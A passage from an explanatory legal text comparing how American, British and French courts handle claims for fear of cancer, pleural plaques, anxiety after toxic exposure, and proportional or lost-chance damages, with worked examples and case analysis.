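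This distinction poorly describes what happens to the body, since a fibre that lodges in the lung can do far more lasting damage than a bump from a streetcar. Breyer relied more on the number of possible claimants and the difficulty of judging their fear. An estimated 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. A jury might have to decide how frightened a reasonable person would be on learning that her risk of dying of cancer was 28% instead of the usual 23% or so.

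The evidence of Buckley's distress was ambiguous. He had complained to supervisors and investigators, but had also turned down the chance to transfer to other work and kept smoking against medical advice. Buckley argued that heavy exposure and a measurable risk proved his distress at least as well as a minor symptom would. Breyer answered that common-law judges sort cases into categories so that they don't have to examine each claimant's sincerity.

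### Fear that accompanies another disease

The U.S. Supreme Court treated workers who were already ill more favourably in *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers* (2003). The claimants were six former railway employees with asbestosis, a noncancerous scarring of the lungs that causes breathlessness. They sought compensation for their fear of developing cancer as well as for the asbestosis.

The medical evidence was much stronger than Buckley's. Experts on both sides said that about one asbestosis sufferer in ten dies of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung or abdomen. The risk of dying of lung cancer was 39% for smokers with asbestosis and about 2.5% for non-smokers. Five of the six men had smoked. The trial judge told the jury to award nothing for cancer or the raised risk of it, but to include any reasonable fear of cancer in damages for pain and suffering. The jury awarded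 each man between about $770,000 and $1.2 million. Nobody knows how much of this was for fear, because the railway never asked the jury to itemize its verdict.

The Court approved the judge's instruction by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg relied on old dog-bite cases, in which victims recovered for the wound and also for their fear of rabies, even if the disease was not probable. She added that claimants must prove their fear to be "genuine and serious", and thought the evidence of it here "notably thin". One of the men had not testified to any concern about cancer, and another was more afraid of his shortness of breath.

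Justice Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, objected that asbestos causes both asbestosis and cancer, but asbestosis does not cause cancer. On his view, a man with asbestosis fears cancer because a doctor has told him about a statistical association, not because of anything he feels in his lungs, so his fear is the same as Buckley's and should be treated the same way. Ginsburg relied on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which a defendant who has caused bodily harm is liable for distress resulting from the harm "or from the conduct which causes it". Kennedy read those words as covering immediate shocks, such as the fright of a man who sees a car about to hit him and then breaks his leg.

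The rule can treat two equally exposed workers differently, as Kennedy said, but illness was a rough guide to risk. Medical texts before the Court suggested that asbestos raises the risk of lung cancer only in people who have asbestosis, and the six men's chance of mesothelioma alone was at least twice the highest estimate of Buckley's added risk of death. Requiring illness also limits the number of claimants. In one study, 18% of people exposed in the 1950s had asbestosis at their first examination, compared with 2% of those exposed later.

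Kennedy, dissenting, also worried that awards for "brooding, contemplative fear" would leave nothing for people who later developed cancer. He pointed out that most states let a worker with asbestosis sue again if cancer appears, and he would have postponed compensation for the fear until then. Ginsburg replied that a man who fears cancer for the rest of his life but never gets it would then receive nothing for that fear.

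Breyer, who also dissented, calculated that a diagnosis of asbestosis raises a non-smoker's chance of dying of cancer from about 22% to about one in three. He could not see how a jury would put a price on the extra fear. He would have allowed compensation only for fear severe enough to interfere with everyday life and work. That limit is sensible because it depends on things witnesses can observe. The majority declined to rule on it because nobody had argued it at trial.

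The U.S. Supreme Court enforced the requirement that the fear be "genuine and serious" in *CSX Transportation v. Hensley* (2009). Thurston Hensley, a railway worker with asbestosis and brain damage, had won a verdict of $5 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Bypassing Arguments, High Court Tosses $5M Verdict in Fear-of-Cancer Case*. The trial judge had refused to tell the jury about the requirement, and a Tennessee appeals court thought that such an instruction would hardly sway jurors. The Supreme Court called the refusal clear error and overturned the verdict. The Ninth Circuit's *6.6 FELA—Damages*, guidance for federal trial judges in the western states, still gave this as the rule in August 2026.

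### California's probability threshold

Outside railway cases, state courts need not follow *Buckley* or *Ayers*. Baxter (1993) set out the best-known alternative for California's Supreme Court in *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co*. Firestone had a tyre factory near Salinas and sent solvents and other liquids to the local landfill, which was not built to contain them, despite promising its waste contractor that it would not. In 1984 two couples living next to the landfill discovered benzene, vinyl chloride and other chemicals in their wells. None of the four had cancer, and the experts at trial said they could not quantify the added risk. The trial judge awarded them $800,000 for their fear.

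Baxter refused to require a physical injury. Such a rule lets in every claimant with a trivial injury and shuts out people whose fear is serious but who have no symptoms, and it tempts claimants to exaggerate headaches and lost sleep. He required a probability instead. Without a present injury or illness, a claimant must prove that

- the defendant's negligence exposed her to a toxic substance that threatens cancer, and
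- her fear comes from knowing, with the support of reliable medical or scientific opinion, that she will more likely than not develop the cancer because of the exposure.

Baxter conceded that a person with a 20% or 30% chance of cancer could be genuinely and reasonably afraid, but he would deny that person compensation for practical reasons. Everyone is exposed to carcinogens in air, water and food, so almost anyone could sue. Insurance would become scarcer and more expensive. Drug companies and doctors would face claims from thousands of healthy patients each time new data revealed a side effect. Payments for fear could use up money needed by people who became ill. Without a fixed threshold, juries might also disagree about whether a 2% risk was enough.

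The threshold does not apply if the defendant acted with "oppression, fraud, or malice", California's standard for punitive damages. This includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. Baxter reasoned that the harm that heavy liability does to society matters less when the defendant knew the danger and ignored it, because liability then deters misconduct. The claimant must still have a serious and genuine fear, and her risk must have risen significantly and must itself be significant. Baxter thought Firestone's conduct met the standard. In 1977 managers had circulated a written policy on hazardous waste, then let it lapse after a production manager became angry about the cost.

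Few people could meet the general threshold. If the two risks described in *Ayers* are simply added, even a smoker with asbestosis has only about a 49% chance of dying of lung cancer or mesothelioma. He could still recover in California because he is already ill, but a healthy neighbour of a landfill would need a higher risk than his.

The more-likely-than-not standard is also out of place here, because courts normally use it to decide whether something has happened, and the claimant's fear already has. She can prove that fear without proving that she will get cancer. Baxter's rule in effect rations compensation, and his concession about the 20% risk shows that he knew it. In a separate opinion in *Potter*, George would have let the couples recover even if Firestone had been merely negligent. He thought the majority had departed from well-established tort principles in cases where a defendant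 has contaminated people's water supply.

### Courts that ask only whether the fear is reasonable

Before the case reached Baxter, California's intermediate appeals court had applied a simpler rule. The claimant had to prove negligence and a serious fear that was reasonable in the circumstances. The probability of cancer was evidence that the fear was reasonable, but the claimant did not have to prove a particular figure. Federal judges applying Texas and Maine law, and a New York trial court, had also allowed healthy people to claim for fear after exposure to asbestos.

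Baxter gave such decisions little weight. In several of the cases the claimants had physical injuries, so there were far fewer potential claimants. Others were federal courts' predictions of state law that the state's own courts had never cited. This is a fair account of how little authority there was, but it does not show that a reasonableness test is unworkable. Courts gained more experience with the test in the 1990s, when people sued over possible exposure to HIV.

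Most people who sued over fear of HIV had pricked themselves on a discarded needle or learned that their surgeon was infected, and then tested negative. Many courts required proof of *actual exposure*, meaning that the virus was present and had a route into the body. In *Carroll v. Sisters of Saint Francis Health Services* (1993), a hospital visitor had reached into a container of used needles that she mistook for a paper towel dispenser. Tennessee's Supreme Court rejected her claim because she could not show that any of the needles carried HIV. The rule is easy for courts to apply but hard for a claimant to satisfy when nobody kept the needle for testing.

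In *Faya v. Almaraz* (1993), Maryland's highest court required less proof of exposure but set a stricter time limit on compensable fear. A surgeon had operated on two women without telling them he had HIV, and they learned of his illness from a newspaper. The court allowed them to sue without identifying how the virus might have reached them. They could recover only for distress between hearing the news and receiving their negative test results, because the court considered continued fear after that unreasonable.

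In *Williamson v. Waldman* (1997), a cleaner had pricked herself on a lancet in a medical office's trash and feared she had contracted HIV. The New Jersey Supreme Court asked whether her distress would be reasonable in someone with accurate, generally available knowledge of how HIV spreads. It did not require that she had actually been exposed to the virus.

The limit in *Faya* works because a test can end the uncertainty. In the early 1990s doctors usually relied on a negative result six months after exposure, and current laboratory tests usually give an answer within about six weeks. Asbestos diseases generally take 20 to 40 years to appear, and a clear scan this year does little to predict whether disease will appear in the next decade. A court that applied the same reasoning to asbestos would have to compensate decades of worry or choose an arbitrary cutoff date.

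### Feigned claims, crowds and publicity

Courts have long worried that people will pretend to be afraid. Requiring an injury does not solve this problem. In *Ayers*, all six men were ill, but the evidence that they feared cancer was weak. Ginsburg listed better controls, including jury instructions, verdicts that state the sum for fear separately, and review of the evidence by the judge. Kennedy replied that the Court had already found judgments about sincerity too subjective to limit liability consistently. Both points are sound, because judges can remove the weakest claims but cannot reliably distinguish a moderately frightened claimant from a very frightened one.

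The number of possible claimants is a more serious problem, because it remains even if every claimant is honest. The *Potter* award came to $200,000 per person. Paying that to each of the 21 million Americans exposed to asbestos at work would take $4.2 trillion. Most of them would never sue, and many are not especially worried, but claims from a small fraction could still exhaust the defendants' assets. Baxter's threshold prevents this by excluding almost all claimants. A court could instead limit the amount of each award, as in *Faya*, or require fear that disrupts ordinary life, as Breyer suggested. Either would reduce the total without turning away a badly frightened person whose risk is 30%.

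When publicity causes a plaintiff's fear, it makes more sense to ask whether the information was accurate than to object that news reports, or lawyers looking for clients, created the distress for which the defendant has to pay. People cannot see or feel most toxic exposures, so they have to learn of the danger from somebody, and the two patients in *Faya* were not foolish to believe their newspaper. The New Jersey standard and California's requirement of reliable medical opinion both test accuracy, so a story that exaggerates a minute risk would not support a claim under either.

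Under either standard, damages for fear give a careless company a reason to keep quiet about contamination, unless the law separately punishes it for concealment. A company that discovers it has contaminated a town's water owes nothing for fear as long as the residents do not know. If it warns them promptly, they can arrange tests and stop drinking the water, but they also become frightened and may sue.

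## How do British and French law treat pleural plaques and anxiety after exposure?

British and French courts have dealt with many people in Michael Buckley's position, healthy but afraid after breathing asbestos at work. British law compensates them only if they have an injury, so judges and legislators have argued over whether pleural plaques, which are harmless scars, count as one. French law treats the anxiety as a loss in its own right. French courts at first allowed only people who had worked at certain asbestos sites to claim for it. Since 2019 they have also allowed claims by employees exposed to any toxic substance that creates a high risk of serious disease.

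### What plaques are

Much of the British litigation concerns *pleural plaques*, patches of fibrous thickening on the membrane around the lungs. Asbestos causes them, usually after 20 years or more, and doctors find them on X-rays or CT scans. In the UK Supreme Court's *AXA General Insurance Company Ltd v Lord Advocate* (2011), a case brought by insurers, Lord Hope said that most people with plaques have no pain, disability or disfigurement. The Law Gazette's *Issue of principle* puts the exceptions at about 1% of cases. Plaques do not develop into cancer or asbestosis. *Damages (Asbestos-related Conditions) Bill*, a research paper by Carson (2011) for the Northern Ireland Assembly, reported a medical consensus that they are harmless.

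A diagnosis of pleural plaques is still bad news, because it shows that a significant quantity of asbestos has reached the lungs, and the fibres can cause fatal disease. Someone who has watched colleagues die of mesothelioma may find the diagnosis hard to live with. But the danger comes from the fibres, so a colleague who breathed the same dust and has no plaques faces it too.

English judges awarded damages for plaques in three cases in the 1980s, all brought by people who had worked in naval dockyards. Employers and their insurers then generally settled such claims. The insurers later said they settled because the claims were few and small. English awards ranged from £12,500 to £20,000, according to the Law Gazette.

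### Why the House of Lords rejected the claims in *Rothwell*

Employers eventually contested the claims, and ten went to trial in 2005. According to the Law Gazette's *Damages for pleural plaques*, Mr Justice Holland held that plaques alone were not an injury, but that the fibres in the workers' chests, their risk of disease and their anxiety together gave them a claim. A majority of the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2006. Four test cases went to the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, which unanimously ruled against the workers in *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* on 17 October 2007.

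In *Rothwell*, which Lady Black quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018), Lord Hoffmann defined the damage that negligence requires as being "worse off, physically or economically". A change in the body is not enough, since a successful operation changes the body for the better. Lord Hope was willing to call plaques an injury, but he thought the law gives damages only for injuries that do harm. Otherwise people could sue over the smallest cut or bruise, at a cost out of proportion to the claim.

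The workers could not rely on their risk of future disease, because English law does not treat a mere risk as damage. The plaques also added nothing to that risk, which the fibres had created. The Law Lords rejected the argument about anxiety for a similar reason. The workers feared asbestosis and mesothelioma, which the plaques could not produce, so their anxiety was not a consequence of the only physical change they could point to.

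Lord Scott rejected Holland's idea of adding the elements together, remarking that "nought plus nought plus nought equals nought", according to Pinsent Masons' *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)*. Lord Hope reasoned that other losses might support a low-value claim, but that a claim for plaques had no value.

Lord Scott's sum is less conclusive than it sounds. The first nought, for the plaques, is a medical finding, but the other two, for the risk of disease and the anxiety, are legal rules. Most people would pay to remove a real chance of mesothelioma, and severe worry makes a person's life worse. The workers' difficulty was that the plaques contributed nothing to the risk or the worry. If two men have breathed the same dust and are equally frightened, adding up the elements would compensate only the one with plaques. A court could treat them alike by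 compensating both or neither, and compensating both would have meant abandoning the present-injury rule.

One of the workers, Mr Grieves, had developed clinical depression after his diagnosis. Psychiatric illness can count as damage in English law, but he also lost, because his employer could not reasonably have foreseen that a person of ordinary fortitude would become mentally ill in his circumstances. He relied on *Page v Smith*, in which the House of Lords had allowed recovery for psychiatric injury if the defendant could have foreseen physical injury. Thompsons Solicitors' *House of Lords rejects pleural plaques claim* explains that the Law Lords answered that the foreseeable event, an asbestos disease, had not happened, and that he had become ill from worrying that it might.

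### Scotland and Northern Ireland reverse the decision

The British Asbestos Newsletter's *Issue 69 Winter 2007-08* (2007) estimated that people with plaques stood to lose up to £25 million a year in compensation, or £1.4 billion in all. A Scottish judge soon followed *Rothwell*, and the Scottish government asked its parliament to overturn it.

Under the Scottish Parliament's Damages (Asbestos-related Conditions) (Scotland) Act 2009, asbestos-related plaques are "a personal injury which is not negligible" and therefore support a claim for damages. The Act also covers pleural thickening and asbestosis that have not impaired the person's physical condition. It applies as if it had always been the law, except to claims that the parties had already settled or the courts had already decided. Courts must ignore the 20 months between the *Rothwell* decision and the Act's commencement on 17 June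 2009 when deciding whether a claim is too late.

Workers must still prove that their employer was negligent. If they do, they can also claim for the anxiety that accompanies the plaques, because the plaques are now an actionable injury. The Act does not help an equally exposed worker whose scans are clear. Scottish law therefore treats the two workers differently even though both are frightened, a result the House of Lords avoided by denying compensation to both.

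Several insurers asked the courts to strike the Act down, arguing that it was irrational and violated their right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. They said it would expose them to claims of millions of pounds a year and perhaps several billion in total. That total is hard to reconcile with the newsletter's figure of £1.4 billion for the whole United Kingdom.

The UK Supreme Court dismissed the insurers' appeal in October 2011. It accepted that the Act would take the insurers' money and so engaged their property rights, but it would not overrule an elected parliament on social policy unless the parliament's judgment was manifestly without reasonable foundation. It also found the burden proportionate, because only negligent employers would be liable and anyone who insures against liability accepts that unforeseen events may increase it. The court said the Act could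 also be seen as preserving the position before *Rothwell*. This point is persuasive, since insurers had been settling these claims for about twenty years. The justices also held that courts can review Acts of the Scottish Parliament, but not for irrationality.

The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Damages (Asbestos-related Conditions) Act (Northern Ireland) 2011* similarly made plaques "actionable damage". Claims became possible on 14 December 2011. Thompsons Solicitors' *Pleural Plaques Compensation in Northern Ireland* (2011) suggested that claims could be worth up to £15,000, but the firm represents claimants, so this figure may be optimistic. England and Wales have no equivalent statute, and *Rothwell* still applies there.

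### Why sensitised workers won in *Dryden*

*Rothwell* did not establish that an injury must have symptoms. In *Cartledge v Jopling* (1963), the House of Lords held that steel workers whose lungs were scarred by silica dust had suffered damage before they felt any symptoms. The scars reduced their lung capacity, made them more vulnerable to bronchitis and tuberculosis, and shortened their life expectancy. The workers lost as a result of this ruling, because their claims had arisen before they knew they were ill and the time for suing had run out.

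In *Dryden* the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether another symptomless condition, sensitisation to platinum salts, was more like silica scarring or plaques. Johnson Matthey, which made catalytic converters, had failed to clean its factories properly, and three workers were exposed to the salts. Their immune systems began to produce an antibody to them. Most people sensitised in this way will develop an allergy if exposed again, with running eyes, skin irritation or breathing problems. When a routine skin test detected the antibody, the company barred the workers from areas where they might encounter the salts. It moved one to another job, at what he said was much lower pay, and dismissed the other two.

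The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both ruled for the company. They reasoned that the antibody did no harm by itself and that the workers would never develop the allergy once they were removed from the salts. That left only lost pay, which the economic loss rule excluded. The company described the danger as "a theoretical but no practical risk".

All five Supreme Court justices disagreed. Lady Black treated sensitisation as the first of the allergy's two stages. People who are not sensitised can work around platinum salts, and the workers had lost that ability. The company's barrister had conceded that someone negligently made sensitive to sunlight would have a claim, but he argued that platinum salts were different because nobody meets them in everyday life. Lady Black replied that everyday life varies, and that for these workers it had included working with platinum. She compared them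 to a coffee taster who loses a refinement of taste that nobody else would miss. Because the sensitisation was an injury, the workers' lost pay was an ordinary consequence of it rather than a purely financial loss.

| Symptomless condition | What it can lead to | What the person has lost | Damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silica scarring (*Cartledge*) | Further decline, other lung diseases, earlier death | Some lung capacity | Yes |
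| Pleural plaques (*Rothwell*) | Nothing, except in rare cases | Nothing physical | No, except by statute in Scotland and Northern Ireland |
| Platinum sensitisation (*Dryden*) | Allergy after further exposure | The ability to work near platinum salts | Yes |

A commentator writing for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2020) finds the reasoning inconsistent. Lady Black said that a worker who was going to retire a few days after the skin test would still have an injury but would receive less for it. The commentator thinks his claim should fail under *Rothwell* because he would lose nothing in practice. Lady Black's position is defensible if the injury is the lost bodily capacity, whether or not the person meant to use it. It is harder to reconcile with her remark that the workers "must change their everyday lives", because the retiring worker would not need to change anything.

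The distinction between *Dryden* and *Rothwell* also has little to do with how much danger the workers faced. The platinum workers could avoid illness by staying away from the salts, but English law compensates them because they had already lost money by changing jobs. The asbestos workers cannot remove the fibres, which may kill them, yet they must wait to see whether they fall ill before they can claim.

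### How France came to compensate anxiety

French lawyers call the loss a *préjudice d'anxiété*, or anxiety damage. The claim developed from an early-retirement scheme. Under a law of 23 December 1998, people who worked at asbestos sites officially listed by ministers can stop work early and receive an allowance. On 11 May 2010 the employment chamber of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, held that people who had worked at a listed site could also claim damages from their employer for this anxiety. The workers in that case had to undergo regular medical examinations. The Cour de cassation (2019) later described the loss as permanent worry that an asbestos disease could appear at any moment.

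People who worked at listed sites have an unusually easy claim. According to SUD Industrie's *Réparation du préjudice d’anxiété d’un salarié exposé à l’amiante* (2019), a trade union's guide, they need not prove that they were exposed, that their employer was at fault or that they are anxious, because courts presume all three. If so, even a calm worker can recover, and the name of the loss is slightly misleading, since the award looks more like compensation for having worked somewhere dangerous.

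People who had worked for employers not on the list could not claim, however much asbestos they had inhaled. On 3 March 2015 the Cour de cassation overturned an award to a plumber in the state electricity and gas service because his employer was not on the list. In *Question écrite n° 83915*, a parliamentary question to the health minister, Doucet presented the ruling as a threat to exposed workers. Much like plaques in Scotland, the list separated people who could claim from equally exposed people who could not.

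The court removed that barrier on 5 April 2019, in a case between Électricité de France and one of its workers. It sat as a plenary assembly, which brings together judges from all its chambers. Under the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n°643 du 5 avril 2019 (18-17.442)* (2019), any employee whose exposure to asbestos creates a high risk of serious disease can sue the employer for breach of its ordinary duty of safety, even if the site is not on the list.

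The new claim is harder to prove than the old one. The employer has a defence if it can show that it took the protective measures the labour code requires. As Éditions Dalloz (2019) explains, exposure does not automatically mean that the employer broke its duty. To award damages, a court must identify the anxiety that the particular worker has suffered because of the risk, and it cannot rely on general grounds such as how frightening asbestos is. The court accepted the principle on which the Électricité de France worker's claim depended, but it still partly overturned the ruling against the company.

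Five months later the court applied the new rule to much larger groups. FNATH's *Préjudice d’anxiété* (2019), a statement by a victims' association, lists 39 railway workers from the Marseille area, 17 sailors and 732 miners from Lorraine. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence had rejected the claims of the railway workers and sailors solely because they did not qualify for the early-retirement scheme, so the Cour de cassation sent their cases back on 11 September 2019.

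In the miners' case, the Cour de cassation (2019) extended the claim beyond asbestos. An employee can now sue over any harmful or toxic substance if he proves that:

- he was exposed to it
- the exposure created a high risk of a serious disease
- he has personally suffered anxiety as a result

The employer can still argue that it met its duty of safety. Éditions Dalloz notes that French law has had two systems of proof since these rulings, one for people entitled to the asbestos allowance and another for everyone else.

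The change also helped some workers whose cases were already under way. One man had lost in an appeals court that followed an earlier Cour de cassation ruling in his own case. A litigant could not normally challenge an appeals court for obeying such a ruling. But on 2 April 2021 the Cour de cassation (2021), again in plenary assembly, let him rely on the 2019 rule because an appeal was still open to him when the law changed.

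Time limits caused difficulty from the beginning. A law of June 2008 set a general period of five years for civil claims. In *Question écrite n° 42400*, another parliamentary question, Fasquelle raised the concern that this limit would exclude asbestos workers who had left their employer more than five years earlier. According to SUD Industrie's 2019 guide, people from listed sites had five years from the publication of the order listing their site. That starting date helps people who had left long before the listing, but it cannot apply to workers whose sites were never listed. The guide also warned that the steps a worker needed to take to obtain the best award depended on the court.

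### What each system treats as the loss

The differences are clearest for workers without symptoms whose employers carelessly exposed them to asbestos and whose anxiety falls short of a psychiatric illness.

| Worker | England and Wales | Scotland and Northern Ireland | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, no plaques | No claim | No claim | Claim if the risk of serious disease is high |
| Anxious, with plaques | No claim | Claim for the plaques and the anxiety | Claim if the risk of serious disease is high |
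| Not anxious, with plaques | No claim | Claim for the plaques | Claim only if the site is listed |

All three United Kingdom jurisdictions require a bodily loss. The Scottish and Northern Irish statutes changed the legal status of pleural plaques but left that general rule alone. French courts treat the worker's anxiety as the loss and use the level of risk to decide who deserves compensation. This resembles the American fear claims, but the French test is more generous than California's more-likely-than-not threshold. French courts require a "high" risk without giving a percentage, so it is unclear whether Buckley's estimated 1% to 5% would be enough.

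France limits the number of claimants in another way, because the 2019 rulings rest on an employer's duty to its employees. A family living beside the same factory would need a different legal basis. English judges have been less willing to base liability on the employment relationship. The *Dryden* workers argued that their contracts contained an implied promise to protect them from financial loss, but both lower courts rejected this argument. The Supreme Court did not need to rule on it because it had already found an injury.

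## Can a person recover damages for a raised chance of future harm?

Medical monitoring pays for tests, and damages for fear or anxiety pay for worry. Neither pays for the illness that the claimant may eventually get. Some claimants ask for that as well, in one of three situations:

- *A future disease or disability that is more likely than not.* A crash blinds a man in one eye, and his doctors think there is a 60% chance that he will lose the sight of the other.
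- *A smaller raised risk.* The crash is the same, but the chance is 15%.
- *A lost chance of cure.* A patient already has cancer, and a doctor's delay in diagnosing it cuts her chance of recovery from 40% to 10%.

Under the traditional American rule, the man with the 60% risk receives full damages for the second eye, as if its loss were certain. The man with the 15% risk receives nothing for it. The patient also receives nothing for her lost chance, because she would probably not have recovered even with prompt treatment. These results all follow from the more-likely-than-not standard. *Proportional damages* replace it with a sliding scale:

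damages = added probability of harm × damages for the full harm

### A worked example

Suppose a factory carelessly exposes 1,000 people to a chemical that raises their lifetime risk of a cancer from 10% to 14%, and a court would award $1 million for each cancer. About 140 of them will develop the cancer instead of 100. The factory will have caused about 40 cancers and $40 million of loss, but nobody can tell which of the 140 people would have stayed healthy without the exposure.

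Under the more-likely-than-not standard, the factory pays nothing. Before anyone falls ill, each person's risk of cancer is 14%, far below 50%. After the cancers appear, a patient can show only that the factory caused 40 of the 140 cases, so the probability that it caused hers is 28.6%.

Proportional damages cost the factory $40 million whenever it pays, leaving interest aside. At exposure, each of the 1,000 people receives 4% of $1 million, or $40,000. At onset, each of the 140 patients receives 28.6% of $1 million, or about $285,700. With hindsight, some people receive too little and others too much:

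| Group | More-likely-than-not standard | Proportional, paid at exposure | Proportional, paid at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people whose cancer the factory caused | $1 million too little each | $960,000 too little each | About $714,300 too little each |
| 100 people who would have had cancer anyway | Correct | $40,000 too much each | About $285,700 too much each |
| 860 people who never have the cancer | Correct | $40,000 too much each | Correct |
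| Factory's total bill | $0 | $40 million | $40 million |

The formula should use the added probability of cancer rather than the total. Multiplying $1 million by 14% for each exposed person would make the factory pay $140 million, including $100 million for cancers it did not cause.

### Risks that accompany an injury

Connecticut adopted proportional damages in a case about a botched operation. Ann Petriello was sixteen weeks pregnant when an ultrasound showed that the fetus had died. Her obstetrician used a suction device to remove it, tore her uterus and pulled part of her small intestine through the hole. Another surgeon had to remove about a foot of intestine. The repair probably left adhesions, bands of internal scar tissue that can block the bowel. The surgeon who removed the intestine thought a blockage was a remote possibility, but another expert, who had consulted published studies,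 put the chance at 8% to 16%.

In *Petriello v. Kalman* (1990), the Supreme Court of Connecticut held that a patient could recover for the risk of a future bowel blockage in proportion to the size of that risk. If a blockage would justify damages of $200,000, a 12% chance of one would justify $24,000. The court was concerned that a claimant has to claim for everything in one trial, within three years of the negligent act, and that no court can correct the award later. An all-or-nothing rule therefore compensates some people for complications that never occur and leaves others with complications and no compensation. The court also thought proportional damages were fairer to defendants, who would owe 60% of the loss for a 60% risk instead of all of it.

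The Illinois Supreme Court followed in *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital* (2002). A surgeon had removed only part of a tube through which Diane Dillon received chemotherapy. The remaining nine centimetres travelled to her heart, where the tip lodged in the wall and the rest floated free. Almost all the doctors she consulted thought it safer to leave it there. Experts put her risk of infection at between close to zero and 20%, and her risk of an irregular heartbeat below 5%. The jury awarded $3 million for past and future pain and suffering and $500,000 for the increased risk of future injuries.

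The court approved the principle but ordered a new trial on the $500,000 award because nobody had told the jury to scale it to the probability of harm. Scaled that way, $500,000 would be the right award for a 20% risk of a $2.5 million loss, or a 5% risk of a $10 million loss, if infection were the only danger. The Chief Justice dissented on this point, arguing that jurors would already understand from the word "risk" that they should consider probability.

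The Illinois judges quoted Connecticut's standard jury instruction as a model. Under it, jurors multiply full damages by the probability that the harm will occur. If they read it literally, jurors would wrongly count the total risk rather than only the risk the defendant added. This would make little difference to Petriello if nearly all her risk came from the operation, but it would be a serious error in a case about a common cancer.

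Neither decision helps a healthy person who has been exposed to a toxin. Petriello had lost part of her bowel, and Dillon had a piece of tube in her heart. The Connecticut court required "a present injury which has resulted in an increased risk of future harm". The Illinois court relied on a lower court's statement that the increased risk is itself a present injury, but in *Berry*, the 2020 case about lead in Chicago's water, it refused to let people sue for the risk alone.

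The requirement fits the courts' main reason for departing from the traditional rule. An injured person must sue soon or lose her claim, so the court has to put a value on her future at that trial. Someone who isn't yet injured can usually wait to see whether harm develops, although latent disease creates problems of proof and bankruptcy. The requirement can still look arbitrary, because a resident with a 16% risk of cancer and no symptoms may be in more danger than Petriello was.

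### Lost chances of cure

A patient with a lost-chance claim is already ill, and the uncertainty is about what proper treatment would have achieved. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama was 42 when he first told his doctor, Neil Birnbaum, about heartburn and difficulty breathing when he ate. Birnbaum knew that Matsuyama's smoking and his early life in Korea and Japan put him at higher risk of stomach cancer, but diagnosed acid reflux without ordering tests. Almost four years later, a scan found a tumour, and Matsuyama died within months.

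In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court treated a patient's lost chance of survival as an injury in itself. The jury had found that Matsuyama's chance of survival was 37.5% when his doctor, Birnbaum, was first negligent. It valued the death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, or $328,125, plus $160,000 for pain and suffering. Birnbaum argued on appeal that awarding damages for a lost chance lowered the standard of proof. The court disagreed, because the family still had to prove that his negligence had more likely than not reduced the chance. It added that an estimate of 49% is no more speculative than one of 51% if the evidence is equally good.

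The court adopted the usual lost-chance formula, which multiplies full damages by the fall in the chance of survival. In the court's example, a fall from 45% to 15% with full damages of $600,000 gives an award of $180,000. The jury assumed that Matsuyama's chance had fallen to zero, although experts put it between zero and 5%. A remaining chance of 5% would have reduced the award to $284,375, but the defence had not raised this specific objection in time.

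The formula can make the doctor pay too little, which the court's illustration does not show. Of 100 such patients, 55 would have died even with good care and 85 die after the negligence, so the doctor causes 30 deaths, or $18 million in damages at $600,000 each. If only the families of the 85 sue and each receives $180,000, the doctor pays $15.3 million. The $2.7 million shortfall is the formula's award for the 15 patients who survive despite a reduced chance. A court could let survivors claim too, or it could award each bereaved family 30/85 of the full damages, about $211,800. This is the same choice as whether to pay the factory's neighbours when they are exposed or when they fall ill. If the chance of survival falls to zero, as Matsuyama's jury assumed, nobody survives and both methods give the same award.

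The Massachusetts court confined its ruling to medical negligence. Expert evidence about survival is usually better in medicine than elsewhere, and doctors undertake to give their patients the best chance they can. Many patients also start with a less than even chance of surviving, so the all-or-nothing rule would leave their doctors immune from liability. These reasons do not extend easily to polluters, who do not undertake to improve anyone's health.

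Three years earlier, in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords had rejected a similar claim by three votes to two. Malcolm Gregg showed his doctor a lump under his arm, and the doctor wrongly told him it was harmless. It was a lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The mistake delayed treatment by nine months and reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords denied him damages because he probably would not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

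English judges were willing to value chances in other cases. If a head injury brings a 20% risk of epilepsy, they add a sum for that risk, as Connecticut and Illinois now do. They have also compensated a woman who missed the final of a beauty contest and clients whose solicitors let a deadline for suing pass. Lord Nicholls, who would have allowed Gregg's claim, thought it indefensible to pay for a lost financial opportunity but not for a lost chance of life. He also noted that a patient whose chance fell from 60% to 40% could receive full damages, while one whose chance fell from 40% to nothing would receive none.

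The majority distinguished between lost chances on other grounds. According to *Gregg v Scott* (Stevens, 2005), a note written on the day of the decision, Lord Hoffmann would treat a chance that depends on a human decision differently from one that depends on physical facts. Stevens doubted this, since what a person would have decided is also a fact. Baroness Hale made the stronger distinction that a lost chance to make money is already a financial loss, while a lost chance to avoid an injury is not a physical injury. This explains why the two fit differently into existing legal categories, but it does not show that the patient has lost nothing, and the Massachusetts judges thought he had lost something of great value.

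As the law firm CMS explains, Gregg also argued that the delay had let the tumour spread, that this was a physical injury, and that his damages for it should include his reduced chance of survival. This would have put him in much the same position as Petriello, but the majority rejected this argument too.

The cost of allowing such claims also counted against him. The doctor's lawyers warned of a large bill for the National Health Service and said that Parliament should decide. Lord Nicholls called this a "formidable submission" but would have limited claims to patients who lost a significant part of a reasonable chance. Even his rule would not have helped people whom a defendant had merely exposed to a harmful substance, because it covered only patients who were already ill or injured when the doctor was negligent.

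### Mesothelioma and the English exception

English law treats risk as the basis of liability in one group of cases, which involve mesothelioma. The victims had often worked for several employers, each of which negligently exposed them to asbestos, and medical science could not identify whose fibres had caused the cancer. If three employers were responsible for equal exposure, the probability that any particular one had caused it was one third. Without this exception, all three would escape liability even though each had negligently exposed a blameless worker.

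In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords allowed claims by mesothelioma victims who could not prove which employer had caused their disease. It was enough that an employer had materially increased the risk of mesothelioma (Jerjes and Upile, *English law for the surgeon III*, 2012).

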